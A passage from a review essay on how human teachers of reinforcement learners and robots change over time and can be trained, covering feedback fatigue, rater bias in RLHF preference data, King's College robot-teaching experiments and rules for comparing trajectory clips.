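Here θ is the set of numbers that define the policy, π(s, a) is the probability of the action just taken, f is the feedback and α is the size of the adjustment. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and f = 0 changes nothing, so the agent keeps what it has learned when the praise stops. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy settles at a point where no small change would improve it. COACH also credits feedback to what the agent was doing a moment earlier, because people take time to react. The researchers used COACH to teach a robot five behaviours.

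*Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) offers more direct evidence that changes in a person's feedback can carry information. The researchers recruited 791 people online to train virtual dogs to walk home from any of four tiles in a row. The dog starts on the tile next to the door, so if the teacher only rewards it for going home, it never learns what to do on the other three. The teacher has to train it to walk away from the door first, and then to walk back towards it. The researchers later replayed each person's feedback to 1,000 simulated dogs, keeping the rewards for each move on each tile but shuffling their order. None of the simulated dogs learned the task. Shuffling didn't change the average reward for each move on each tile, so the dogs failed because the order had changed. Order presumably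 matters less in tasks that don't require this kind of reversal.

Asking a person the same question twice is a good way to check their consistency on fixed items, but when they are judging an agent's action, the test is fair only if the agent has not changed in the meantime. This should be less of a problem when people compare two chat answers side by side, because they can see both. Scores on an absolute scale are more vulnerable, because someone who has got used to better answers may start giving the old ones lower scores.

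### What changes within a session

The amount of feedback often falls during training, as expected if people praise the agent less as it improves. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), people trained TAMER agents under four conditions that varied whether the trainers competed and whether they were to use facial expressions as well as keys. In all four, feedback became more frequent early in training and then dropped steeply. Sophie's teachers, by contrast, were still increasing their rewards three quarters of the way through. This may be because a TAMER agent responds quickly and soon leaves little to correct, while Sophie's progress became visible late.

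MacGlashan and colleagues point out that trainers may give less feedback over time because they are tired, not only because the agent is doing well. If the agent starts making mistakes again, a trainer who cut back because it was doing well should give more feedback, while a tired one may not.

Something close to this happened to Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, who watched 104 pairs of people play ten games each. One player, the learner, had eight seconds to steer a robot around and collect coloured shapes without seeing what they were worth. The other, the teacher, could see the values and sent chat messages after each game, with no time limit. Over 1,040 games, 63 per cent contained evaluative messages such as "Good job", 34 per cent contained descriptions such as which colour was valuable, and 6 per cent told the learner what it should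 have done instead. (Some contained more than one kind.)

Teachers gave many descriptions at first and shifted towards evaluation as the learners' scores improved. Tiredness is unlikely to explain the whole trend, even though evaluations take less work to type, because the teachers went back to describing when the learners did badly in the sixth game. The shift doesn't show that the teachers were becoming more skilful, since someone who was already a good teacher might make the same shift with every new learner. The learners were also people, who could make sense of descriptions that many agents could not use.

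Other studies point to people's effort declining over time. In *Ask-AC*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022) paid ten people to advise an agent in DoorKey, a small maze game. The agent asked for advice only when it was uncertain, to spare the advisers. Every agent learned the task well, but performance dropped slightly late in training. The researchers observed that people's concentration often fell as the session went on, and they blamed the resulting wrong advice for the drop. They report no measure of attention, so this explanation is their interpretation.

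Asking teachers too many questions can have a similar effect. Bignold and colleagues recount a study by Cakmak and Thomaz in which the learner's constant questions frustrated and bored the teachers. Some reported that they had "turned their brain off" or lost track of what they were teaching. Zhang and colleagues describe one response to this problem, from Amir and colleagues, who studied the limits of people's attention when monitoring an agent. They had the person and the agent jointly choose the states where feedback was most needed.

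Fatigue can be studied more closely in long labelling jobs, because the order of the labels is recorded. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) follows three annotators who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. On average, an annotator gave the same label about 1.4 to 1.5 times in a row in the first batch, and 1.7 to 1.9 times in the sixth and seventh. Runs of five or more identical labels also became more common, mainly for two of the annotators and in the batches where agreement fell most steeply.

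That looks like inattention, but run length also depends on the mix of texts. With three equally common labels in random order, runs of the same label average 1.5 items. If one label makes up 60 per cent of the items and the other two 20 per cent each, the average rises to about 1.8, even if attention stays the same. But a change in the mix should affect everyone who labels the same texts, and the third annotator's runs lengthened less consistently than the other two's. The falling agreement is also easier to explain by fatigue. Fatigue is therefore a reasonable explanation, but three annotators are too few to settle the question.

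### What changes over days and weeks

There is little evidence on how people who judge language-model outputs change over longer periods. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists annotator drift among the common sources of error in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. Few public datasets can be used to check for drift. Ghafouri and colleagues note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the widely used ones lack repeated items or records of when people gave their answers.

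Studies that do repeat judgements mostly test whether people make the same choice again. After its three-day repeat, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on choices that people had called "much better", because the weaker preferences were too inconsistent. People changed their choice in 24 of the 75 comparisons, but that total doesn't show whether their standards shifted or their choices varied at random. If, for example, 20 of the 24 changes favoured the longer answer, their standards probably shifted, whereas an even split would more likely be random variation.

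The annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* still recognised nearly all the identical pairs in their second round, so attention need not drop sharply between sessions. People also seem rarely to change their minds for a reason. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed only one of the 44 inconsistencies they classified to a real change of preference. None of these three studies scored the later judgements against a better standard, so they cannot show whether anyone had improved.

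Fatigue that makes people click at random weakens the signal without pushing it in any direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, worry about something worse. They suggest that raters who work for long periods under distressing conditions may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in such a state, and the state raises the probability of choosing the validating answer by δ, the overall probability becomes

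p = p₀ + f · δ

where p₀ is the probability without the effect. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even choice becomes 53 to 47, which a Bradley–Terry reward model turns into an advantage of about 0.12 points for the validating answer. More labels collected under the same conditions would not remove it.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk did not measure any rater's state. Their numbers are illustrative, and their evidence that annotation work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation. They acknowledge that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited. They propose an audit, and a pilot that would look for the predicted style in the outputs of public models. The pilot could not trace that style to tired or distressed raters, because the style could have many causes, including a developer's deliberate choice. Their most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for answers that offer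 validation grows with exposure to distressing content. Testing it requires records of individual raters over time, which the companies do not share. It would count against the hypothesis if preferences stayed stable after an audit adjusted for changes in topics, models and guidelines.

### Four things that can change

If someone's feedback improves over several sessions, the person may have learned more about the task. Students in Bignold and colleagues' study reported a better understanding of Mountain Car after a single episode. But time spent on a task does not guarantee learning. In *Fostering Human Learning in Sequential Decision-Making* (2023), people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Those who received feedback on their moves improved, and also did better on related puzzles, while those who received none did not improve consistently from trial to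 trial. Someone who labels answers for weeks without hearing which labels were wrong is in much the same position as the group without feedback. A project can check a teacher's knowledge of the task separately by having the teacher perform the task or state the rule.

The person may instead have learned more about the agent, as Sophie's teachers did. People who lack this knowledge can reject good help. In *Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks* (Koert, Kircher and colleagues, 2020), 20 inexperienced people taught a robot that could question their input after an initial phase. Some rejected its suggestions, particularly if they did not understand how it learned. Asking teachers to predict what the agent will do after a given reward would test this knowledge, but teachers who have it may not be able to use it. All of Chuang and colleagues' participants could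 see the dog's current preferences, and some could also preview how each possible reward would change them. The preview did not raise the success rate, although successful teachers needed slightly fewer steps with it.

People's effort can rise or fall while their knowledge stays the same. A bonus may make them more careful on the second day, and a long session may make them less careful. Hidden test questions, response times and the share of steps that get a response help detect these changes, if researchers also check whether the agent still needed correcting.

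Untrained people have some teaching skill. According to Zhang and colleagues, Ho and others found that people demonstrate a task differently when they mean to teach it than when they are just doing it, and that imitation-learning algorithms benefit substantially more from demonstrations meant to teach.

But how well people teach depends on the agent. Chuang and colleagues' participants succeeded with about half of the dogs that ignored future rewards, but with fewer than a quarter of those that gave future rewards the most weight. An optimal teacher needs 11 steps on average for either kind, while the people who succeeded took between 21 and 25. Someone who has become good at teaching one agent may have to learn again how to teach another.

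To find out whether people get better at teaching with practice, researchers would have to give the same person several fresh copies of one agent and compare the results in order. Studies that could have made this comparison often haven't. For *Deep TAMER* (2017), nine people each practised for ten minutes before training a bowling agent for fifteen, but the experimenters didn't record the practice. Chuang and colleagues had each person train three dogs but combined the results for all three when calculating success rates. In studies that train people to give feedback, the unguided comparison groups come closer to a proper test, because their members repeat the task without instruction.

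## Training people to demonstrate and to give rewards

The most direct evidence on whether people can learn to teach an agent comes from a series of robot experiments at King's College London, all reported in papers co-written by the roboticist Matthew Howard. In most of them, one randomly assigned group of novices practised with guidance and another without it, so the experiments test both training and practice alone.

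To guide anyone, the researchers needed a standard of good teaching, and they took it from machine teaching. Ordinary machine learning starts from data and looks for a good model. Machine teaching starts from the model that the learner should end up with and looks for the data that would produce it:

D* = argmin ρ(A(D), θ*), with at most n examples in D

Here D is a set of examples, A is the learner's algorithm, A(D) is what it learns from them, θ* is the target, and ρ measures the gap between A(D) and θ*. The teaching dimension is the smallest number of examples, n, that can teach the target. Suppose a robot must learn which objects fit in its hand and already assumes there is some cut-off width. Two objects are enough, one that just fits and one that is just too wide. According to *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills*, Khan, Mutlu and Zhu gave people a task of this kind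 in 2011, and none of the participants used the provably best strategy.

Solving the machine-teaching problem requires knowing θ*, and anyone who already knows it hardly needs a human teacher. The King's group therefore uses machine teaching only for practice tasks with a known answer. People see how their teaching differs from the best teaching, and the group hopes they will then teach better on tasks where only they know what the robot should do. After the guidance ends, a retention test on the same task and a transfer test on a new one show whether this works.

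### Two examples at right angles

The simplest case is a pendulum with a motor. The skill is a rule for the motor's torque u, given the pendulum's angle q and its speed of rotation v:

u = k sin q + d v

The numbers k and d define the skill, and the robot has to learn them from two examples, each consisting of a state and the right torque for it. The pair (sin q, v) is the state's feature vector, scaled so that its length is at most 1.

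Let the first feature vector be (1, 0) and the second (cos ω, sin ω), so that ω is the angle between them. Each torque contains a random error, ε₁ or ε₂, with variance σ²:

u₁ = k + ε₁

u₂ = k cos ω + d sin ω + ε₂

The robot reads k from the first equation, with an error of ε₁. It then solves the second for d, with an error of (ε₂ − ε₁ cos ω) / sin ω. The expected sum of the two squared errors is

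σ² + σ² (1 + cos² ω) / sin² ω = 2σ² / sin² ω

This is smallest when ω is a right angle. At 30 degrees it is four times as large, and at 10 degrees 33 times. For example, the torque on the pendulum depends only on k when the pendulum is horizontal and still, and only on d when it passes the vertical at speed. If the two examples are nearly alike, the robot has to work out d from a small difference between two torques, and the errors outweigh that difference.

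*Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* turns this into a teaching-quality score out of 100:

s = 100 |det Φ|

Φ is the matrix whose columns are the two feature vectors. If both vectors have length 1, the determinant is sin ω, where ω is the angle between them, so vectors at a right angle score 100 and vectors 30 degrees apart score 50. With more than two parameters, the exact optimum is hard to find and there can be several, so the researchers also use a large determinant as the condition for good examples in that case.

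The score measures a person's choice of examples. It does not include the torques, k, or d, and the same pair of states gets the same score whatever the skill.

### Help that stays on

In the earliest King's study, Sena and Howard never took the help away, so their results concern assisted teaching. In the first of their two experiments, 30 people guided a small robot arm by hand through a maze, and the robot then had to find its own way from 140 starting points. Teaching efficiency was the share of those points from which it succeeded, divided by the number of demonstrations. The median was 7.6 per cent without feedback and 13.4 per cent when a map showed, after each demonstration, which starting points now worked. Adding rules about where to demonstrate next raised the median to 14 per cent, not a significant further gain.

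Sena and Howard call the increase from 7.6 to 13.4 an improvement of about 180 per cent, but 13.4 is about 1.8 times 7.6, which is an improvement of 76 per cent. Every participant went through all three conditions, apparently in the same order, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

In the second experiment, 36 plant nursery workers taught a robot to remove plants from a tray of 100, in three sessions of up to 15 minutes. One group of nine watched the robot try the four corners and the centre of the tray after every demonstration, and averaged 23.5 per cent efficiency. The average was 15.3 per cent for those who chose the robot's tests themselves, 13.9 per cent for those who saw it try the plant they had just demonstrated, and 12.8 per cent for those who saw nothing until the session ended.

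That last group provides a small test of practice without guidance. After each session its members could watch the robot attempt any plants they liked, and then they taught it again. Their efficiency in the third session was 11.4 per cent, slightly below their own average, compared with 27.0 per cent for the group that watched the corners and the centre. Watching the robot evidently helps only if it attempts something informative, and novices did not know what to ask for.

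People who stop early can score higher on efficiency, though, even when they have taught the robot less. One demonstration that covers 30 plants scores 30 per cent, while five that cover 90 plants score 18 per cent but produce a far more useful robot. The most efficient group also left the most plant positions untaught, 827 in total against 485 to 619 in the other groups. Its members may have run out of time, because every demonstration was followed by five attempts of about 25 seconds each, which took two minutes in total.

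### Taking the help away

*Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* describes the first test of whether the benefits of guidance last after it ends. Thirty-two people chose pairs of states for a pendulum, and the system supplied the matching torques with some random error. In one round, half of them saw the score for their choice and could revise it as often as they liked before submitting. The guided group's scores rose by 39 points on average, while the unguided group's fell by 4. The robot's movements also became more accurate in the guided group, but the difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.062).

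Without the score on screen, the guided group was only 3 points above its starting score and no longer differed significantly from the unguided group. Both groups were also tested on a second skill, moving quickly without overshooting, for which neither had received guidance. The guided group's scores on this skill rose by 35 points, while the unguided group's fell by 1 (p = 0.029).

Transfer without retention is odd, especially because the score doesn't depend on the skill. A pair of states that earns 90 points for the second skill would also have earned 90 for the first, and participants took the two tests one after the other. The researchers interpret the transfer result as a sign of general learning, but the lack of retention is equally strong evidence against it. With 16 people per group and one pair of states per test, either result could be due to chance.

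Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024), in *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill*, trained a different part of the skill. They showed that the robot's error has an upper limit with two factors:

error ≤ (a factor set by the choice of states) × (the distance between the teacher's actions and the best actions)

The pendulum experiment addressed the first factor. Zhu and colleagues addressed the second by choosing the states themselves and asking people to draw an arrow for the action the robot should take in each one. Over eight rounds, the guided group saw the best arrow beside their own after drawing. The practice skill was reaching a point, and the transfer skill was reaching a line. Thirty-two people taught a simulated arm, and another 32 taught a real one.

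With the simulated arm, the guided group's error, measured as the distance between the learned and target parameters, was 69 per cent lower by the end of the guided rounds. It was still 51 per cent lower after the arrows disappeared, and 50 per cent lower on the new skill. In absolute terms, it fell by 1.51 on the old skill and 1.47 on the new one, compared with 0.22 and 0.06 in the unguided group. With the real arm, the guided group's error fell by 88 per cent under guidance, was still about three quarters lower after guidance ended, and fell by 77 per cent on the new skill. The unguided group's error barely changed on the old skill and rose on average on the new one, with a wide spread.

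The paper's headline figure, an improvement of 78.83 per cent, is the average of the 69 and 88 per cent improvements people achieved with the arrows still on screen. The gains that lasted were smaller, though still large. They may have lasted better than in the pendulum experiment because people had eight guided rounds instead of one, or because an arrow shows what to change while a score only shows that something is wrong. Because the experiments differ in both respects, comparing them can't separate the two explanations.

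The new skill was similar to the old one. For the real arm, both skills are defined as moving a fifth of the remaining distance, either straight towards the point or by the shortest path to the line. Zhu and colleagues noticed that people's first arrows pointed towards the target but were too long. Most of the unguided group then kept adjusting the direction without changing the length. Someone who had learned to draw shorter arrows had already learned much of what they needed for the line.

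### Learning to give rewards

In Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, the teachers gave evaluative feedback instead. Twenty people used a slider to rate eight moves of a small robot arm, which then learned a policy from those eight numbers. Eight is the teaching dimension here, because the learner has eight unknowns. When the task was to reach a point, the correct rating was

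r = −0.01 (D² + m²)

where D is the distance from the target before the move and m is the length of the move, both in millimetres.

This formula does not include the direction of the move. If the arm is 50 mm from the target and moves exactly onto it, the correct rating is −50, and if it moves 50 mm the opposite way, the rating is also −50. The learner separately calculates where a move leads and the later value of ending up there. A teacher who rewards a move for going the right way, as most people would, therefore counts the consequences twice. Knox and colleagues had found the same confusion in the agent instead of the teacher, when their Mountain Car agent treated approval of a single action as reward to be added up over time.

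Training therefore had to correct a natural habit. Over five phases, the guided group rated moves that varied in one respect at a time, while a second bar on the slider showed the ideal rating. They could learn that equal distances deserve equal ratings, that direction makes no difference, and that larger distances and longer moves both deserve lower ratings. In one practice item, the arm lands on the target but still gets the worst rating on the scale, −100, because the move is so long. The last phase mixed everything at random.

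Afterwards, without the second bar, the guided group's ratings were 83 per cent closer to the ideal, and the paths of the robots they taught had 89 per cent less error (p = 0.013). The unguided group rated the same moves and did not change significantly on any measure. On a new skill, reaching a line, the guided group's ratings had 64 per cent less error. Their robots' paths had 70 per cent less error, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.27), although the abstract presents it as an improvement. Sun and colleagues suggest that path error is a poor measure of teaching when the target is a line, because many different paths earn the same total reward. They may be right, but there is still no firm evidence that the robots learned the new skill better.

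Some of the p-values that Sun and colleagues report are too small for a test on ten people. For the improvement in ratings on the practised skill, they report p = 9.78 × 10⁻¹⁴ from a Wilcoxon test, which compares people before and after by the sign and rank of their changes. With ten people there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. A value near 10⁻¹⁴ is possible if the test treats all 80 ratings as independent, but they are not, because someone who misunderstands the scale will misjudge all eight moves. The p-value for ratings on the new skill, 4.73 × 10⁻⁹, has the same problem. The p-value for robot paths on the practised skill, 0.013, is possible with ten people.

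The researchers also trained ten more people to demonstrate the movements, using Zhu and colleagues' method. On the practised skill, robots that learned from demonstrations were more accurate than those that learned from rewards for runs of up to 2.8 seconds, but less accurate for longer runs.

### Successful demonstrations that teach badly

All these tasks were simple enough for the researchers to calculate the best way to teach them. Nobody can do this for the neural networks that modern robots learn with. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, instead tried several styles of demonstration on the robot and trained people in the one that worked best.

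They began with scripted demonstrations in a simulator, where an arm had to grasp an object or insert a peg. All the demonstrations completed the task. In one style, the path, the angle of the gripper and the timing stayed consistent across the 30 demonstrations in a set. In each of the other styles, one of the three varied. The table gives the trained robot's success rate.

| What varied between demonstrations | Grasping | Insertion |
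|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Path | 10% | 12.5% |
| Gripper angle | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Timing | 2.5% | 0% |

A project that kept every demonstration that completed the task would have accepted all of these sets. The difference arises because the robot has to predict an action from what it sees, so a teacher who does different things in similar situations gives it contradictory examples.

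For both the pendulum and the simulated robot, the best teaching varies the situation and keeps the response to it consistent. The best pendulum examples were as different as possible in the states they covered, but the rule linking state to action stayed the same. The simulated robot started from random positions, so its examples covered different states too.

Twenty novices then learned to demonstrate in the consistent style. They moved real objects by hand while a headset showed a virtual gripper at their fingertips. For the ten in the guided group, the headset also showed a tube to stay inside, the preferred grip angle, and a bar that turned red when they moved too fast. Each novice made 90 practice demonstrations with a prism. The researchers then removed the cues, collected 30 new demonstrations per person and task, and trained a separate robot policy on each set.

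Robots taught by the guided group lifted the prism in 14 per cent of attempts before training and 75 per cent afterwards. For the unguided group, the rate went from 17 to 15 per cent. Both groups had also tried a cube at the start but did not practise with it. On the cube, the guided group's rate rose from 22 to 91 per cent and the unguided group's from 22 to 25 per cent. On a longer task, placing two objects in a bowl in order, the rate was 55 per cent for the guided group and zero for the unguided group.

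In each of these comparisons, all ten guided participants did better than all ten unguided ones. If guidance had no effect, a random split of the 20 people would produce this result in a given comparison about once in 185,000 times, so luck is not a plausible explanation even with such small groups. The mechanism is visible in the demonstrations, which became more consistent with guidance. With the prism, the typical difference in gripper angle between two demonstrations by the same person fell from about 19 degrees to 4 in the guided group and stayed at about 21 in the unguided group.

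All 20 people came back about two months later and taught two new tasks without cues or a refresher. In the first, the robot had to reach round an obstacle, which it could do on either side, and people demonstrated both routes. The guided group's robots succeeded in 48.5 per cent of attempts and the unguided group's in 24.5 per cent, and both groups' robots used both routes. In the second, the robots had to grasp five kinds of fruit, and the average success rate was 84.6 per cent for the guided group and 45.6 per cent for the unguided group.

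The advantage clearly lasted, but how much the skill had faded is unknown because nobody repeated the prism or the cube. The tasks also differ in difficulty, since the unguided group did far better with fruit than with blocks despite having no training in between. Only the gap between the groups is informative, and a gap of 39 points on fruit is not directly comparable with one of 60 on the prism.

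Another ten novices used ARCap, a system that warns people about things like collisions, speed and movements the robot cannot make. The warnings stayed on while they recorded their final demonstrations, but their robots still succeeded in only 20 per cent of attempts with the prism, 27 per cent with the cube and none with the two objects. General warnings help people avoid failed demonstrations, but every demonstration here already succeeded. The guided group had learned to demonstrate the task the same way each time.

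### Results from other laboratories

In *How Can Everyday Users Efficiently Teach Robots by Demonstrations?*, Sakr, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found lasting gains with a similar approach. They had 24 novices teach a robot arm a larger version of Sena and Howard's maze. A program tested the robot from every part of the start zone and estimated where the robot was least certain, based on how far its attempts ended from the goal and how often they hit an obstacle or left the maze. A headset then directed the novices to give their next demonstration there. After three guided trials, the novices taught the same maze without help, then a reversed one in which the robot had to reach a wide zone from a single point.

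Efficiency rose by 140 to 164 per cent on the original maze and by 146 to 198 per cent on the reversed one, depending on the display people had trained with. The robots succeeded from about as many places as before, but people gave fewer demonstrations. The median fell from six or seven to four, mostly in the corners. At equal coverage, those medians imply a gain of only 50 to 75 per cent, so the reported averages probably overstate the typical participant's improvement.

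Sakr and colleagues had two groups with different displays but no unguided group, so their experiment alone cannot separate the effect of training from that of repetition. Repetition is an unlikely explanation, because the unguided groups in the King's experiments repeated similar tasks and did not improve. Sakr's participants gave more demonstrations than they needed, whereas Sena and Howard's novices had tended to give too few in the maze. Eight of Sakr's 24 participants also felt that they had performed worse after training, and some of those eight doubted that so few demonstrations could be enough.

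An agent can also guide people by requesting particular demonstrations. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (Hou, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 26 people who used a joystick to show a simulated arm how to push a cube past an obstacle. Each person chose the starting positions for ten demonstrations, gave ten that the agent requested, then chose ten more. For half the participants, the agent's requests started with easy cases near the goal and gradually moved further away. For the other half, the agent requested the cases it was most uncertain about.

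Seven of the 13 people in the easy-to-hard group said they had adopted a similar order afterwards. The success rate of the group's robots rose by a median of 15 percentage points from the first set of demonstrations to the last, compared with zero in the other group. With the last set, the median success rate was 90 per cent in the easy-to-hard group and zero in the other. On a new task with a second obstacle, the medians were 45 per cent and zero.

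These differences are weaker evidence about the teachers than they seem, because each group's demonstrations trained a different algorithm. With an expert's demonstrations, the easy-to-hard method reached 100 per cent on the first task, while the other reached about 40. If an algorithm mostly fails whoever teaches it, better teaching will hardly show in its results. Every group received requests, so the 15-point gain could also have come from practice with the joystick, which many participants found awkward. Ten of the 26 also had extensive experience of machine learning. The changes in strategy are better evidence that people can learn a way of teaching from an agent's questions, though the participants reported these changes themselves.

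### What the unguided groups were missing

None of the unguided groups at King's improved reliably. How much this shows about practice alone depends on whether people could see the results of their teaching. In the 2026 experiment, the practice demonstrations weren't used to train a robot, so each person in the unguided group apparently made 90 of them without learning whether any were useful. *Training People to Reward Robots* also doesn't mention participants watching the robot act on their ratings. In ordinary use, a person would see the robot drop the prism and might try something else.

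Zhu and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, because after each phase of their experiments everyone watched the robot reproduce what it had learned. The nursery workers could also watch their robot after each session. Neither group improved, so seeing the result is apparently not enough for people to find the faults in their own teaching, at least within a single visit. None of the studies followed unguided people who taught regularly for weeks and could see the results.

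It is also unclear how much of the guidance people needed. Most of what they learned fits in one sentence: draw shorter arrows, ignore the direction when you rate a move, use the same path and grip every time, and start from the corners. None of these experiments included a group that received only that sentence. In earlier work at Georgia Tech, Cakmak and Thomaz found that people who taught a robot a concept in their own way fell short of the best strategy in several respects. In a second experiment, they tried to get people to use that strategy, and those who did taught much faster, although some parts came more naturally than others. A written rule might therefore provide much of the benefit of training when the lesson is about which examples to choose. It would probably help less with holding a gripper within a few degrees of the same angle, which takes physical practice.

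Someone also has to know what the sentence should say. In the earlier King's experiments, it came from a task with a known solution. In the 2026 experiment, experts compared four styles they had defined by hand, then set the width of the tube, the preferred grip and the speed limit for one robot. A project with a new robot would have to repeat that work before training anyone, and if the experts chose a poor style, people would learn to teach consistently badly.

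The King's group also tested its trainees only with the kind of learner they had trained for, and not everything they learned applies to other kinds. A person who has learned to ignore direction when rating moves teaches the robot in *Training People to Reward Robots* well. The same ratings would teach a TAMER agent to stay where it is, because it picks whatever action it expects people to approve of most, and the shortest move gets the best rating at any given distance from the target.

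## Training and helping people who compare outputs

When people compare two clips or two answers, the value of their labels also depends on the algorithm that learns from them. To infer what people value from their choices, the algorithm has to assume a rule by which they compare the options. If they use a different rule, it will infer the wrong values, even from careful labels. Training can therefore help without changing people's values, by bringing the rule they use closer to the one the algorithm assumes.

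### Two rules for comparing clips

Most algorithms that learn from comparisons assume that people tend to prefer the clip in which the agent collects more reward. Researchers call this total the partial return, because a clip usually shows only part of a task. The main alternative is that people prefer the clip with the better decisions, whatever the agent has earned so far. The measure for this is regret, the amount by which the agent's moves have lowered the best total it could still reach:

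regret = V*(start) − (reward in the clip + V*(end))

V* is the total reward the agent would collect from a given state if it made the best possible decisions from then on. A clip without mistakes has a regret of zero. This form of the formula applies to tasks where every action has a predictable result.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) uses a driving game to show how the two rules can disagree. A van loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for collecting a coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal, which ends the game. Suppose the van starts five moves from the goal, so the best possible total is 50 − 5 = 45. In one clip it drives three moves straight towards the goal, and in the other it drives three moves directly away and picks up a coin.

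| | Towards the goal | Away, with a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the clip | −3 | −2 |
| Moves left to the goal | 2 | 8 |
| Best total still possible | −3 + 48 = 45 | −2 + 42 = 40 |
| Regret | 0 | 5 |

People who compare total reward pick the clip with the coin, while those who compare the quality of the decisions pick the clip in which the van heads for the goal. If people judge decisions by regret and the Bradley–Terry formula describes their noise, about 99 in 100 will pick the van that heads for the goal. An algorithm that assumes they compared totals will infer that this van earned about 5 points more. Both vans made three moves, so the algorithm can explain the gap only by giving the coin a value of about −5. The trained agent will then make detours to avoid coins. This error occurs even when people label carefully, and more labels would only narrow the estimate around the wrong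 value.

The two rules agree when both clips start in the same place and run to the end of the task, because neither clip leaves any later steps to consider. This is usually the case for people who rate chat answers, since they read two complete answers to the same prompt. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect the distinction to matter more as developers train language models on longer tasks with many decisions. For example, someone comparing two half-finished programs might prefer the one that already does more or the one with the sounder design.

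### Teaching people the rule

The researchers knew what people were supposed to value because they had first taught everyone the game's point values. They then tried to influence how people turned those values into choices. The table gives the share of choices that matched each rule, for people the researchers had steered towards that rule and for a control group.

| Method | Total reward: control | Total reward: steered | Regret: control | Regret: steered |
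|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the figures | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In the first experiment, 39 people saw each clip's total reward while they chose, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. The researchers did not tell anyone to use the figures, but people's choices shifted strongly towards agreeing with whichever figure they saw. This shows that displaying a figure can change how people compare clips, but the method isn't practical, because anyone who could calculate the figures would already know the reward they were trying to learn.

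In one study, researchers had ten people in each group label 50 pairs each, and every group labeled the same 500 pairs. People in the trained groups learned to calculate either the total score or the best score still possible, then judged six practice pairs without guidance. After a worked example, they judged six more with feedback. They were then told which habits to avoid and judged a final six, again with feedback.

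Conformity rose for both rules, but the gain for regret was small, from 68.8 to 75.4 per cent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0025 for this gain, but with fewer than 500 labels in each group, a rise of that size gives a p-value of about 0.02. Even that treats the labels as independent, although ten people produced each set.

The trained groups also answered a different question. The control group chose the path they preferred, while the people trained on totals chose the path with "the highest score so far". Some of the effect may therefore come from the question and not the lesson. (Even a person who follows that instruction perfectly may not match the rule every time, because three moves on plain road always cost 3 points and many pairs probably tie.)

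In all the control groups, people's choices matched regret more often than total reward, so the usual assumption that people choose by total reward seems to fit untrained people less well. Instead of training people, developers could use an algorithm that assumes they choose by regret, but it would have to recompute the best possible decisions each time it revised its estimate of the reward, which makes learning harder. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that training could still be useful even with a perfect description of how people choose, because that description might be too awkward to learn from.

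The researchers learned reward functions from the labels and checked how often these led to near-optimal driving. Training people on regret improved the results, but training them on totals made the results worse than the control group's, even though those people had followed their rule more closely.

The clips seem to be the main cause. Suppose the algorithm overestimates the reward for every move by 2 points. In a pair of three-move clips, both totals rise by 6, so people's choices between them cannot reveal the mistake. But the mistake does change the van's behaviour, because each move now earns +1 instead of −1, and the van gets the most reward by driving around forever. To reveal the mistake, people have to compare clips of different lengths, in which one van reaches the end early. Only 72 of the 500 pairs were of this kind. When the researchers added 50 artificial pairs in which one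 van reached the goal early, learning from totals improved for every group. People can therefore learn a rule well and still give labels that train the algorithm badly, if the project shows them the wrong pairs.

The researchers also tested whether training carried over to a new game, with a spaceship and different point values. People who had learned to compare totals did so in the new game as well, but people who had learned to compare regret matched that rule no more often than the control group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because the regret group had to learn a difficult calculation and then a second game. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), that group rated staying focused at 2.4 on average, which is higher than the totals group's 1.2 but still nearer to easy than to difficult. They also rated their skill at the calculation lower, at 4.6 out of 7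 against 6.0, so the calculation itself may have been the obstacle. The control group already matched the regret rule 72.9 per cent of the time, which also left less room for improvement.

The reward learned in the new game improved for both rules, even though people's choices had not followed the regret rule more closely. The researchers judged the improvement by eye from the curves, without a statistical test, so it is weak evidence that training on regret helped there.

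Rewording the question takes people about half as long as training, since they do not have to learn a rule. With nine people in each group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices towards total reward, though less than training did. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no reliable effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the van ended up, including good and bad luck. The question instead moved choices significantly towards regret, which ignores luck.

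### How developers select and instruct raters

People who compare complete chat answers are trained mainly in what makes an answer good. For an early OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers gave the labelling company Scale AI written instructions and about 100 example comparisons that they had judged themselves.

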